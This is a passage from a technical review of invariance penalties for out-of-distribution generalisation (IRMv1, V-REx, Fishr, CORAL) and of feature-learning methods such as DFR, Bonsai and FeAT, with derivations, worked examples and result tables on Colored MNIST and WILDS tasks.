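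$$L_0-a\,w\theta+\frac{m}{2}w^2\theta^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\left(w^2+\theta^2\right).$$

Here $a$ is the average product of feature and label, which sets how much the model gains by starting to use the feature. The constant $m$ limits how far the loading grows, and $\mu$ is the strength of the weight decay.

Suppose that both weights are 0.01. Terms that multiply two weights, including the gain $a\,w\theta$, are then of the order of 0.0001, and terms that multiply four are of the order of 0.00000001. If the weights shrink by another factor of ten, the second-order terms shrink by a factor of 100 and the fourth-order terms by 10,000. A second-order penalty therefore shrinks at the same rate as the gain. If λ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain, the weights go back to zero and the model never learns the feature. A fourth-order penalty is always smaller than the gain once the weights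 are small enough, whatever the value of λ, so it can limit how far a feature grows but cannot stop it from starting to grow.

To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty $\tfrac12\lambda_2\gamma w^2$ and a quartic one $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma(w\theta)^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment. For a feature with positive $a$, training then comes to rest at the loading

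$$\beta=\frac{a-\sqrt{\mu^2+\gamma\mu\lambda_2}}{m+\gamma\lambda_4},$$

or at zero if the numerator is negative. The quadratic penalty reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at the finite strength

$$\lambda_{2,c}=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

The quartic penalty only increases the denominator. One of their tests uses $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, for which the formula gives these loadings when one penalty acts alone:

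| Strength | Loading, quadratic penalty | Loading, quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Each feature has its own threshold, the penalty strength above which the model drops it. If the spurious feature has a lower threshold than the invariant one, any $\lambda_2$ between the two removes only the spurious feature. Take a spurious feature with $a=0.8$ and $\gamma=1$, and a weaker but less sensitive feature with $a=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.1$. With $\mu=0.2$, their thresholds are 3 and 16, which leaves a wide range of usable strengths. If the weaker feature had $\gamma=0.6$ instead, its threshold would be 2.7 and the penalty would remove it first, even though it would still be the less sensitive of the two. The order of removal therefore depends on how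 useful each feature is relative to its sensitivity. A feature with $\gamma=0$ has no upper threshold, and the model keeps it at any strength as long as $|a|>\mu$.

### The terms of the IRMv1 penalty

In this model the risk in environment $e$ is $L_{0,e}-c_e\beta+\tfrac12q_e\beta^2$, where $c_e$ is the average of $XY$ there and $q_e$ the average of $X^2$. The scale gradient is $G_e=-c_e\beta+q_e\beta^2$. Squaring it, averaging over environments (the bars below) and writing $\beta$ as $w\theta$ gives the whole penalty:

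$$\lambda\left[\,\overline{c_e^2}\,w^2\theta^2-2\,\overline{c_eq_e}\,w^3\theta^3+\overline{q_e^2}\,w^4\theta^4\right].$$

The penalty has three terms, of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights. It has no second-order term because $G_e$ starts at the same order as the gain, and squaring doubles that order. Wang and colleagues therefore expect IRMv1 to shrink a feature gradually without removing it at any finite λ. The same holds with one weight per feature, where the gain is first-order and the penalty second-order, which is why the loading trapped near zero was 0.0104 rather than 0.

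The leading coefficient, $\overline{c_e^2}$, is the square of the feature's average usefulness plus the variance of its usefulness between environments. Only the variance relates to invariance. For colour in the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the squared average contributes 0.49 and the variance 0.01. For shape, the coefficient is 0.25 and comes entirely from the squared average. So when loadings are near zero, IRMv1 penalises features mostly for being predictive.

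At larger loadings the sixth-order term matters because it is negative when $c_e$ is positive. The next table uses $\mu=0.2$ and a feature from Wang and colleagues' experiments on training speed. The feature's $c_e$ ranges from 0.23 to 0.77 over four environments. The loadings are not published results but are calculated from their formula for runs that start with small weights.

| λ | Loading, full IRMv1 penalty | Loading, fourth-order term alone |
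|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At a loading of 0.19, the sixth-order term more than cancels the fourth-order one, so the penalty is almost flat and raising λ to 4 barely changes the loading. The loading then falls by almost half between λ = 6 and λ = 8. Someone who tried only λ = 1, 2 and 4 would conclude that the penalty has no effect on this feature.

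Under a strong penalty, how much a network uses a perfectly invariant feature can depend on its starting weights. Let $c_e=0.5$ and $q_e=1$ in every environment, with $\mu=0.1$. The penalty is then $\lambda\beta^2(\beta-0.5)^2$, which is zero at a loading of 0.5. Weight decay alone holds the loading at 0.40, which makes the outputs slightly too small. A moderate IRMv1 penalty corrects this by raising the loading to 0.47 at λ = 5 and 0.48 at λ = 10. Just below λ = 12, the trap near zero appears. A run that starts with small weights then stops at 0.11, and at λ = 100 it stops at 0.008. A run that starts from the λ = 10 solution stays near 0.48 throughout this range.

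Wang and colleagues predict both non-monotonic paths and sharp drops at large λ for IRMv1, and they attribute both to the sixth- and eighth-order terms.

Other penalties have different leading terms. V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, also starts at fourth order if the environments have equal losses at zero output. Its leading coefficient contains only the variance of $c_e$, so it vanishes for an invariant feature. Fishr, which matches the variance of individual examples' last-layer gradients across environments, also starts at fourth order and shrinks features gradually. CORAL is a fourth-order penalty when it matches only the covariances of a network's internal features across environments. The common version also matches their means, which adds a second-order term and can remove a feature at a finite λ.

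### Tests on small models

Wang and colleagues first checked the thresholds on models with a single feature. They planned 52 settings for penalties with a second-order term but dropped 24 because too few penalty strengths near the threshold gave a clear loading. The other 28 passed their quality checks. In the 20 settings they plot, the measured thresholds follow the predicted ones. This is good evidence for the algebra, but the formula was derived for almost exactly these models.

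A harder test has one invariant feature, one spurious feature that predicts the label better in training, and four pure-noise inputs. There are four training environments, and the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses in the test environments. The product model shows most of the predicted shapes. Penalties that match means remove the spurious feature at a finite strength, V-REx and Fishr shrink it gradually, and IRMv1 has a non-monotonic path. Test performance improved only where a method suppressed the spurious feature and kept the invariant one.

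With 256 training examples per environment, methods began to damage the invariant feature at lower strengths than with 8,192. The reason is clearest for a penalty on differences between feature means. The invariant feature has the same true mean in every environment, but the means of finite samples differ by chance, so the feature appears slightly sensitive to the environment. Its apparent $\gamma$ averaged 0.0286 with 256 examples and 0.0005 with 8,192, compared with more than 5 for the spurious feature. With these values, the threshold formula gives an upper limit on $\lambda$ of about 56 for the small samples and about 3,000 for the large ones. The spurious feature should be gone by about $\lambda = 0.6$ in both cases. More data therefore widens the range of usable strengths, almost entirely by raising the upper limit.

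The researchers then trained ReLU networks (whose units output zero for negative inputs) with one, two or three hidden layers of 32 units on the larger data set. The distinction between removing a feature at a finite penalty strength and shrinking it gradually still held. However, the strengths at which these changes occurred differed between networks, as did the behaviour at large λ for methods with higher-order terms, including IRMv1. Practitioners may therefore be able to use the theory to predict the shape of the path, but not yet to choose λ.

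The image experiment uses a variant of the MNIST task. The digit's shape predicts the label with 25% label noise, as in Colored MNIST, and the spurious feature is a bright patch in the corner. The patch's correlation with the label is between 0.66 and 0.74 in training and −0.70 in the test environments. The experiment measures how strongly the output responds to adding the patch, relative to ERM, and also reports two AUCs. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The first AUC measures how well the model recognises the digits, using noise-free labels and averaging out the effect of the patch. The second is measured in the test environments with noisy labels, where a model that classified the digits perfectly and ignored the patch would get 0.75.

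In one version all four environments contain the same digit images. In the other they contain different images, matched for similarity, and about a quarter as many per environment. These are means over five runs at selected strengths:

| Images | Method | λ | Response to patch | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | – | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
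| Same | Fishr | 30,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Same | CORAL with means | 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.731 |
| Different | ERM | – | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr | 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr | 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When the environments contain identical images, several methods have a wide range of strengths that remove the patch and keep the digits. IRMv1 lost digit information earlier than these methods did, probably because between-environment variance makes up only about 0.2% of the leading coefficient for this patch, so nearly all of the initial penalty falls on predictiveness. When the images differ, the strengths that suppress the patch overlap with those that damage the digits for every method. Fishr responds ten times less to the patch at the higher strength than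 at the lower one, but its test AUC is no better because it has also lost part of the digit feature. The version with different images is more realistic, since real environments never contain identical images. However, it also changes the number of images, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the mismatch.

Penalty strength also affects how fast training settles. Wang and colleagues moved trained product models slightly away from their resting point and counted the gradient steps needed to remove 90% of the disturbance. For penalties that remove a feature at a finite strength, the count rises steeply near the threshold, where the forces on the weights almost cancel. IRMv1 has no such threshold, but its count has a finite peak because the negative sixth-order term flattens the objective around the resting point. Predicted and measured counts differed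 by less than 0.6%. For the spurious feature in the IRMv1 table above, which comes from this experiment, the predicted count is about 190 steps without a penalty, about 1,280 at λ ≈ 6.3 and about 190 again at λ = 100. Training is thus slowest where the loading is most sensitive to λ, so stopping a run early there could misrepresent the path.

These results describe where training converges, mainly near zero loading. The formulas are exact only for the product model with the squared loss and the two artificial penalties. For other losses and networks, they are approximations that worsen as the loading grows, and they don't describe how a network first learns a feature. The largest network tested has two hidden layers of 390 units. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

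### When the feature that varies is a cause

The sensitivity $\gamma$ does not distinguish between a misleading background and a real cause whose effect differs from place to place. It also depends on which combination of inputs is considered. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, two inputs contain the same environment-dependent disturbance with opposite signs, so their sum is stable although neither input is. Penalising each input separately destroyed this combination. A penalty that accounted for the cancellation preserved it, but the researchers had to supply the correct sensitivities, and they note that data from finitely many environments do not determine these uniquely. None of the standard methods they compared consistently kept the combination while removing the spurious feature.

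*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* studies causes whose effect changes. Suppose that $Y=X_1+cX_2$ plus noise, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and that $c$ is 0 in one training environment and 1 in the other. Both inputs are causes of $Y$. For a predictor with weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, zero penalty requires

$$\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2-\phi_1-c\,\phi_2=0$$

for both values of $c$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $\phi_2=0$, so the invariant predictor ignores $X_2$. This adds an error of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. ERM sets $\phi_2=0.5$ and adds 0.25 in each. Ignoring $X_2$ pays off only if the effect may change much more in future: at $c=-1$, the added error is 1 for IRM and 2.25 for ERM.

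The paper proves the general version for any number of independent features, assuming that in at least one training environment only the invariant feature affects the label. It also reports a version of the experiment with twenty inputs, where ten always affect $Y$ and the other ten affect it in only two of the four environments. With λ = 1,000, IRM learned the weights of the first group and suppressed those of the second. The paper acknowledges that ERM would probably do better in this setting, since every input is a cause of $Y$ and none is spurious.

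Its proposed remedy, partial invariance, applies IRM only to environments that resemble the one where the model will be used. A linear model of house prices, trained on houses built up to 1970 and tested on the four decades after that, shows the effect. Each decade is an environment, and λ is 100:

| Method | Training decades | Mean squared error | Error in the worst test decade |
|---|---|---|---|
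| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Over the full period, IRM does worse than ERM, as expected if the value of some house features changed gradually and IRM discarded them. Dropping the two oldest decades helps both methods and nearly closes the gap in their average error, so most of the improvement in average error comes from choosing more relevant data. IRM then has a clear advantage only in the worst decade. A variant that used all decades for the loss but only the later ones for the penalty had an average error of 0.490, worse than ERM on the full data.

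The method also requires knowing which environments are alike. Construction dates provide that information here, and publication dates provided it in a test on labelling terms in computer science abstracts. In that test, the best partial version reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for IRM and 80.0% for ERM, averaged over three runs. Grunenwald and colleagues met a related difficulty with film texts in which actors' names act as a spurious feature. They conclude that λ needs careful calibration for features like these names, which carry some real information about a film.

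## Training from scratch and training after ordinary pre-training

The result of IRMv1 training depends heavily on the network's starting weights. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained a small network on Colored MNIST at five penalty strengths between 1,000 and 100,000 and kept the best result. From random weights, IRMv1 reached an OOD accuracy of 54.0%, barely better than guessing. When they first trained the network with ERM and then switched on the penalty, it reached 68.9%. Eight other methods for OOD generalisation also failed from random weights at every penalty strength tested.

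Chen and colleagues give a mathematical account of why ERM pre-training matters so much. They follow a small network's training step by step on artificial data and prove four results about how strongly it learns an invariant and a spurious feature. Three of these agree well with the two-feature model, but the last, at least as stated, does not.

### The data and the network

Each input consists of two patches. The first contains both features and the second contains only Gaussian noise:

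$$\mathbf{x}_1=y\,(a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{v}_2),\qquad \mathbf{x}_2=\boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ represent the invariant and spurious features, respectively. The sign $a$ is $-1$ with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment, and the sign $b$ is $-1$ with probability $\beta_e$, which varies across environments. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta_e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2, this is Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, with noise added, so we still call the features shape and colour.

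The network has one hidden layer of $2m$ filters, each a vector that the network multiplies with both patches. An activation function $\psi$ transforms the results. Half of the filters vote for the label $+1$ and half for $-1$, with second-layer weights fixed at $1/m$ and $-1/m$. Training changes only the filters, and Chen and colleagues split each one into the parts that training has added:

$$\mathbf{w}_{j,r}(t)=\mathbf{w}_{j,r}(0)+j\,\gamma^{\text{inv}}_{j,r}(t)\,\mathbf{v}_1+j\,\gamma^{\text{spu}}_{j,r}(t)\,\mathbf{v}_2+\text{(noise from the training examples)}.$$

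Here $j$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, that the filter's output counts towards, $r$ numbers the filters in each half, and $t$ is the training step. The coefficient $\gamma^{\text{inv}}$ measures how much of the invariant feature the filter has learned, and $\gamma^{\text{spu}}$ does the same for the spurious feature.

The four results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Starting point | Activation | Claim |
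|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 | Random weights, then ERM | Linear | Both coefficients grow and converge, and the spurious one grows faster at every step |
| Theorem 4.2 | Random weights, then IRMv1 with large λ | Any sufficiently smooth one | Both coefficients are still close to zero when the penalty has vanished |
| Proposition 4.3 | Converged ERM | Linear | The next IRMv1 step raises the invariant coefficient and lowers the spurious one |
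| Corollary 4.4 | Spurious feature learned, invariant feature barely learned | Linear | The next IRMv1 step lowers the invariant coefficient |

With a linear activation, $\psi(x)=x$, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Apart from the noise, the network is then the two-feature model $f=uX_1+vX_2$ with the logistic loss. The loading $u$ is the sum of the two halves' average invariant coefficients, and $v$ is the sum of their average spurious coefficients. We can therefore check all three results for the linear case by hand.

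### Ordinary training learns both features

Theorem 4.1 assumes that both features agree with the label more often than not ($\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are below one half) and that colour is the more reliable feature on average ($\alpha>(\beta_1+\beta_2)/2$). It also assumes small initial weights, little noise and a small step size.

The proof separates the images on which shape and colour agree from those on which they conflict. When they agree, the margin is $u+v$ if both are right and $-(u+v)$ if both are wrong, so these images affect only the sum of the loadings. When they conflict, the margin is $v-u$ or $u-v$, so these images affect only the difference. The sum and the difference therefore follow separate equations, and under ERM each converges to the value at which the gradients from its two kinds of image cancel.

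With the Colored MNIST rates, both features are right on 63.75% of the pooled images and both are wrong on 3.75%. The sum therefore settles at $\ln(63.75/3.75)=\ln 17\approx2.83$. Colour alone is right on 21.25% and shape alone on 11.25%, which takes the difference $v-u$ to $\ln(21.25/11.25)\approx0.64$. Solving for the loadings gives

$$u=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx1.10,\qquad v=\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx1.73.$$

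Each loading is the log odds that its feature matches the label. The longer formulas in the appendix of Chen and colleagues simplify to the same values. When both loadings start at zero, colour's grows 1.4 times as fast as shape's at first, because each loading's initial growth rate is half its feature's correlation with the label. Shape's loading also keeps growing, and it stays above half of colour's for the whole run.

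ERM can therefore fail when colour reverses and still have learned a good deal about shape.

The theorem applies only with a fair amount of data, because chance differences between environments can hide which feature is more reliable. Its result holds with probability at least $1-2\rho$ if $\alpha$ exceeds the average of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ by at least $\sqrt{2\ln(16/\rho)/n}$ plus a smaller term, where $n$ is the number of examples in the smaller environment. In Colored MNIST the gap is 0.10. For a probability of 90%, the required gap is 0.068 with 2,500 examples per environment, the number in Chen and colleagues' simulation, and 0.107 with 1,000.

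For other activations they only sketch a proof. The sketch relies on an existing theorem that a wide two-layer network trained with the squared loss behaves much like a linear model early in training.

### Penalty from the first step

Theorem 4.2 covers training from random weights with strong regularisation. Chen and colleagues prove it by tracking how $\mathbf{c}(t)$, the vector of all training environments' scale gradients, changes as the filters move. When λ is large, the penalty dominates the filters' motion and $\mathbf{c}$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\lambda\lambda_0$. Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix $\mathbf{H}^\infty$, which measures how much changing the filters to alter one environment's scale gradient also alters the others'. This eigenvalue is large when training can adjust the scale gradients independently and zero when some combination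 of them cannot be changed at all.

Bringing $\mathbf{c}$ below a small tolerance $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\ln(1/\epsilon)/(\eta\lambda\lambda_0)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size. A larger λ shortens this time, so the filters have less time to move before the scale gradients vanish. In the proof, both coefficients are then at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a patch. This is the trap near zero from the two-feature model.

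The theorem requires a λ of at least $1/(\sigma_0|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|^{3/2})$, where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and $|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|$ is the number of training environments. For two environments and $\sigma_0=0.01$, the value in the simulation, the bound is about 35, which is the same order of magnitude as the threshold of 15.8 at which the trap appears for a single feature under the logistic loss. The simulation used $\lambda=100{,}000{,}000$, and neither feature grew.

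Chen and colleagues present the theorem as valid for any number of training environments, but the condition $\lambda_0>0$ appears to rule out the most natural examples. With a linear activation, $\mathbf{H}^\infty$ depends only on each environment's average correlations with the label, which are $(0.5,0.8)$ and $(0.5,0.6)$ for the two training environments of Colored MNIST. A third environment in which colour is right 70% of the time has the pair $(0.5,0.4)$, which is twice the second pair minus the first. The three pairs are therefore linearly dependent, so with unlimited data $\lambda_0$ is exactly zero and the convergence time is infinite. The conclusion probably still holds, because scale gradients that vanish in two such environments also vanish in the third, but the proof does not cover this case.

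The proof also covers only the moment when the penalty has become small, so it does not establish whether the features would grow with much longer training. In the two-feature model with a large λ, they would not, because the trap is a genuine minimum.

### The first step after ordinary training

Proposition 4.3 starts from an ERM run that has fully converged. Its formal version fixes the error rates at those of Colored MNIST, and the proof substitutes these values at the end.

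At the loadings just calculated, the scale gradients under the logistic loss are about $-0.058$ in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and $+0.058$ in the other. As with the squared loss, only the penalty moves the weights from this point. It decreases $v$ by about 1.9 times as much as it increases $u$, which confirms the proposition for any λ above zero and a small enough step.

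Chen and colleagues conclude that longer pre-training should help IRMv1 because the network learns the invariant feature better. The proposition only partly supports this, because it concerns a single step from a single point. Zhang and colleagues found that too much pre-training could lower test accuracy on Colored MNIST by more than 20 points. The theory assumes so much data that the network cannot gain by memorising noisy labels, but a real network that trains for too long does memorise them. When to switch on the penalty is therefore a practical question, and penalty schedules are one way to address it.

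Starting with a network that uses only shape does not stop it from learning colour either. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images without colour, so that it learned only shape, and then trained it on the coloured images with each method's largest penalty. Test accuracy declined for the six methods they plot, including IRMv1, as the network began to use colour. The two-feature model shows how this can happen. At the invariant predictor $(0.5,0)$, adding a small positive colour loading lowers the loss in proportion to the loading but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. The minimum therefore always lies at a small positive colour loading, about 0.10 at $\lambda=1{,}000$. Zhang and colleagues call it a dilemma that the penalties are too strong to optimise from scratch but too weak to enforce their intended constraints.

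### When pre-training has missed the invariant feature

By Corollary 4.4, if ERM has learned colour well and shape hardly at all, the next IRMv1 step makes the shape coefficient even smaller. Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that IRMv1 depends on features that earlier training has already learned well and can hardly recover one that ERM missed.

In the two-feature model with squared loss, whether the penalty pushes $u$ up or down depends on the current weights. At $(u,v)=(0,0.5)$, the scale gradients are $-0.15$ and $-0.05$, and the penalty pushes $u$ down. But at $(0,0.7)$, the best predictor that uses colour alone, the gradients are $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, and the penalty pushes $u$ up.

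The same thing happens with the logistic loss that Chen and colleagues use, so the loss function does not explain the difference. The next table gives the pushes on $u$ when $u=0$ and $\lambda=100$, summed over their two environments. Like the other two-feature calculations here, these are worked examples, not published results.

| Colour loading $v$ | Push on $u$ from the loss | Push on $u$ from the penalty | Total |
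|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.41 | −7.43 | −7.02 |
| 1.0 | +0.34 | −4.34 | −4.01 |
| 1.5 | +0.28 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| 1.73 | +0.26 | +0.99 | +1.25 |

The penalty's push on shape changes sign at a colour loading of about 1.56. Below this value the outputs are too small overall, so the penalty opposes any further increase in the margins, including from shape. Once colour has grown to its best size, 1.73, the outputs are too small in one environment and too large in the other, so moving weight from colour to shape reduces both errors. The change of sign does not come from how well the network has learned shape, since $u$ is zero in every row.

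The proof in the appendix of Chen and colleagues does not show which row applies, because it assumes a spurious coefficient of constant size without giving a value, and never fixes λ. It substitutes the three error rates into the terms of the update and then states the conclusion. With those error rates and $v=1.73$, the conclusion is false at every λ, because the loss and the penalty both push $u$ up. With $v=1$, it is true only if λ exceeds about 8, since the loss outweighs the penalty below that. The corollary therefore needs an upper limit on the spurious coefficient and a lower limit on λ.

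We also can't infer much about where training ends from a first step that lowers $u$. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ with the squared loss, a run that starts at $(0,0.5)$ and takes small steps first lowers $u$ to about $-0.06$ while the colour coordinate grows. Then $u$ rises, and the run ends near $(0.54,0.10)$, as does a run from the ERM solution. However, a run that starts at $(0,0.3)$ ends in the trap near zero.

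The premise is also odd because ERM on these data never passes through a point where colour is well learned and shape is not. Shape's loading is always more than half of colour's. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weaker invariant correlation, networks' preference for simple features or the architecture could produce such a state. That is plausible for real images, but the data model with the error rates used in the proof includes none of these causes.

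Depth may be a better explanation for why IRMv1 struggles with poorly learned features. In the product model that Wang and colleagues study, the loading is $w\theta$, so the gradient for $w$ is the loading's gradient multiplied by $\theta$, and the gradient for $\theta$ is the loading's gradient multiplied by $w$. If both weights are tiny, the loading hardly changes, whether the gradient would raise or lower it. The network of Chen and colleagues has a fixed second layer, which removes this effect.

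### Refitting only the last layer

If ERM learns the invariant feature anyway, its hidden layers may not need to change. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed keeping an ERM network's hidden layers and retraining only its last layer. This method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), uses a small data set in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label. For Colored MNIST, this would be a few images coloured at random.

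Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) similarly argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ERM already learns sufficient features and that the bottleneck is finding a robust linear predictor on top of them. They expect retraining the last linear layer on a little data from the target environment to work very well. Their own method doesn't need this data. It adjusts the features of each environment to a common form and fits one linear predictor to the result. This is a convex problem, so it has none of IRMv1's false minima.

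Chen and colleagues apply DFR to features from several real tasks. The tasks come from WILDS, a collection of data sets in which the test data differ from the training data in a realistic way. These are the results for a network trained with ERM, before and after refitting:

| Task and measure | ERM | ERM features, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images), average accuracy | 74.30 ± 5.96 | 95.14 ± 1.96 |
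| CivilComments (online comments), worst-group accuracy | 55.53 ± 1.78 | 77.34 ± 0.50 |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst-group accuracy | 33.58 ± 1.02 | 41.96 ± 1.90 |
| iWildCam (camera traps), macro F1 | 28.22 ± 0.78 | 23.15 ± 0.24 |
| Amazon (product reviews), 10th-percentile accuracy | 51.11 ± 0.63 | 48.00 ± 0.00 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every species equal weight. Refitting greatly improves results on the first three tasks and worsens them on the last two. Refitting used information that was unavailable to ERM. For Camelyon17, for example, Chen and colleagues had no suitable extra data set and used a random split of the training and test data, so the data used to refit the last layer included images from the test hospital.

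The gains show that ERM features can contain the information needed for the task even when ERM itself predicts badly, but not that a method could find the right last layer using only the training environments.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, test DFR on medical data. They agree that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but find that the retrained model is still susceptible to spurious correlations. The hidden layers still encode the spurious feature, and the last layer has only a few examples from which to learn not to use it.

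Theorem 4.1 is sometimes a weaker explanation for DFR than it appears. Chen and colleagues argue that retraining the last layer works because ERM has already learned both features. In their linear network, however, every filter receives the same update apart from its sign, so training adds shape and colour to each filter in the same proportion. The hidden units therefore all end up computing nearly the same mixture, and a new last layer could separate the two features only by using the small random differences between the initial filters. DFR needs shape and colour to dominate different hidden units, and the theorem does not show that ERM produces such units.

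### Bonsai: forcing the network to find more features

Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view that the features themselves are often too poor. Their method, Bonsai, trains a network to represent many useful features before applying any invariance penalty.

Bonsai begins with discovery rounds. The first round trains a model with ordinary ERM and stops before it overfits. Bonsai then splits the training data into examples this model classifies correctly and examples it gets wrong, and trains a new model from random weights to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. Later rounds add more groups in the same way.

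Suppose the first model follows colour on Colored MNIST. The split, which requires no environment labels, then puts every image whose colour agrees with its label in the first group and the rest in the second. Any use of colour lowers the loss in one group only by raising it in the other. Shape matches the label on 75% of the images in each group, because its errors are independent of colour's errors, so the second model does best by using shape alone.

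In a final synthesis round, one network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier models, using shared hidden layers and a separate linear output for each model. To do this, its hidden layers must represent both colour and shape. An invariance method such as IRMv1 can then start from these layers, either training them further or freezing them and fitting only the last layer.

On Colored MNIST, with two discovery rounds, IRMv1 reached 66.5 ± 1.5% accuracy when it could change the Bonsai features and 69.9 ± 0.6% when they were frozen. ERM pre-training gave 68.9 ± 1.1%, and a network trained without colour reached 72.1 ± 0.2%. Freezing helps because the penalty is too weak to keep the hidden layers from drifting back towards colour. The gain from frozen features over ERM pre-training is small. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose penalty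 strengths and pre-training lengths by test accuracy. They point out that this favours ERM pre-training, whose result depends heavily on its length.

Camelyon17 is a harder test, with 302,436 training images from three hospitals and a fourth hospital for testing. Here they followed the rules of the benchmark and chose settings on held-out data from the training hospitals or on a fifth hospital. With the fifth hospital as a guide, test accuracies over five runs were these:

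| Features | ERM last stage | IRMv1 last stage |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, trainable | 70.2 ± 8.7 | 68.5 ± 6.2 |
| ERM, frozen | – | 70.7 ± 10.0 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, trainable | 74.7 ± 4.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.6 ± 2.6 | 79.1 ± 2.1 |
| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 73.3 ± 5.3 | 75.5 ± 3.8 |

Frozen Bonsai features raise accuracy by eight points or more and make the runs much more consistent. ERM benefits from them as much as IRMv1 does, and the invariance penalty adds only half a point, well within the error bars. A third discovery round hurts performance because it finds weaker features that take up capacity in the shared layers.

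Zhang and colleagues cite the frozen ERM row as evidence, against Rosenfeld and colleagues, that ERM features are not rich enough for this task. I read the disagreement differently because DFR later achieved 95% using ERM features on the same data set.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the last layer to data from the three training hospitals, whereas DFR also used images from the test hospital. Both results can be right because the ERM features contain the necessary information, but data from the training hospitals alone is not enough to identify which combination of features to trust. That combination seems easier to identify with Bonsai features.

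### FeAT: adding features without forgetting the old ones

Chen and colleagues derive Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) from their analysis. Like Bonsai, it sorts the training examples by whether the current model gets them right, but it keeps one set of hidden layers throughout and needs no synthesis round.

In round $k$, FeAT gives the network a fresh last layer $w_k$ on top of the current hidden layers $\Phi$ and trains both on

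$$\max_{i}\,\ell_{\mathcal{D}^a_i}(w_k\circ\Phi)+\kappa\sum_{i}\ell_{\mathcal{D}^r_i}(w_i\circ\Phi).$$

The augmentation sets $\mathcal{D}^a_i$ contain the examples that the model of an earlier round misclassified, plus the full training set as a starting point. Minimising the largest of the losses on these sets forces the network to learn features that work where the old ones failed. The retention sets $\mathcal{D}^r_i$ contain the examples that the model of round $i$ classified correctly. FeAT keeps that round's last layer $w_i$ and requires it to keep working with the changed hidden layers, so the network cannot simply overwrite the features it learned earlier. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between learning new features and retaining old ones.

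After each round, FeAT sorts the training examples again and adds the new sets. It stops when training accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, which suggests that no useful feature is left. It then averages the last layers into one. Storing every set and last layer takes a lot of memory, so the experiments use a lighter version that keeps only those from the latest round.

Chen and colleagues report what happened in each round on Colored MNIST:

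| Round | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on retention set (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.08 ± 0.14 | – | 11.08 ± 0.30 |
| 2 | 71.87 ± 0.96 | 88.11 ± 4.28 | 70.64 ± 0.62 |
| 3 | 84.93 ± 1.26 | 43.82 ± 0.59 | 10.07 ± 0.26 |

In the first round the network learns colour, which predicts the label correctly on 85% of the training images, and in the second it learns shape. In the third it returns to colour and ruins the retained features, so the method has to stop after two rounds. The damage shows up in the accuracy on the retention set, so no test data is needed to detect it.

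For the main comparison, they trained IRMv1 on top of frozen features from each method. They added a variant of Colored MNIST in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour 75% or 80%, so that the invariant feature is the stronger one. OOD accuracies for IRMv1 were:

| Features | Colored MNIST (%) | Variant with stronger shape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, trainable | 67.29 ± 0.99 | 76.89 ± 3.25 |
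| ERM, frozen | 59.81 ± 4.46 | 73.84 ± 0.56 |
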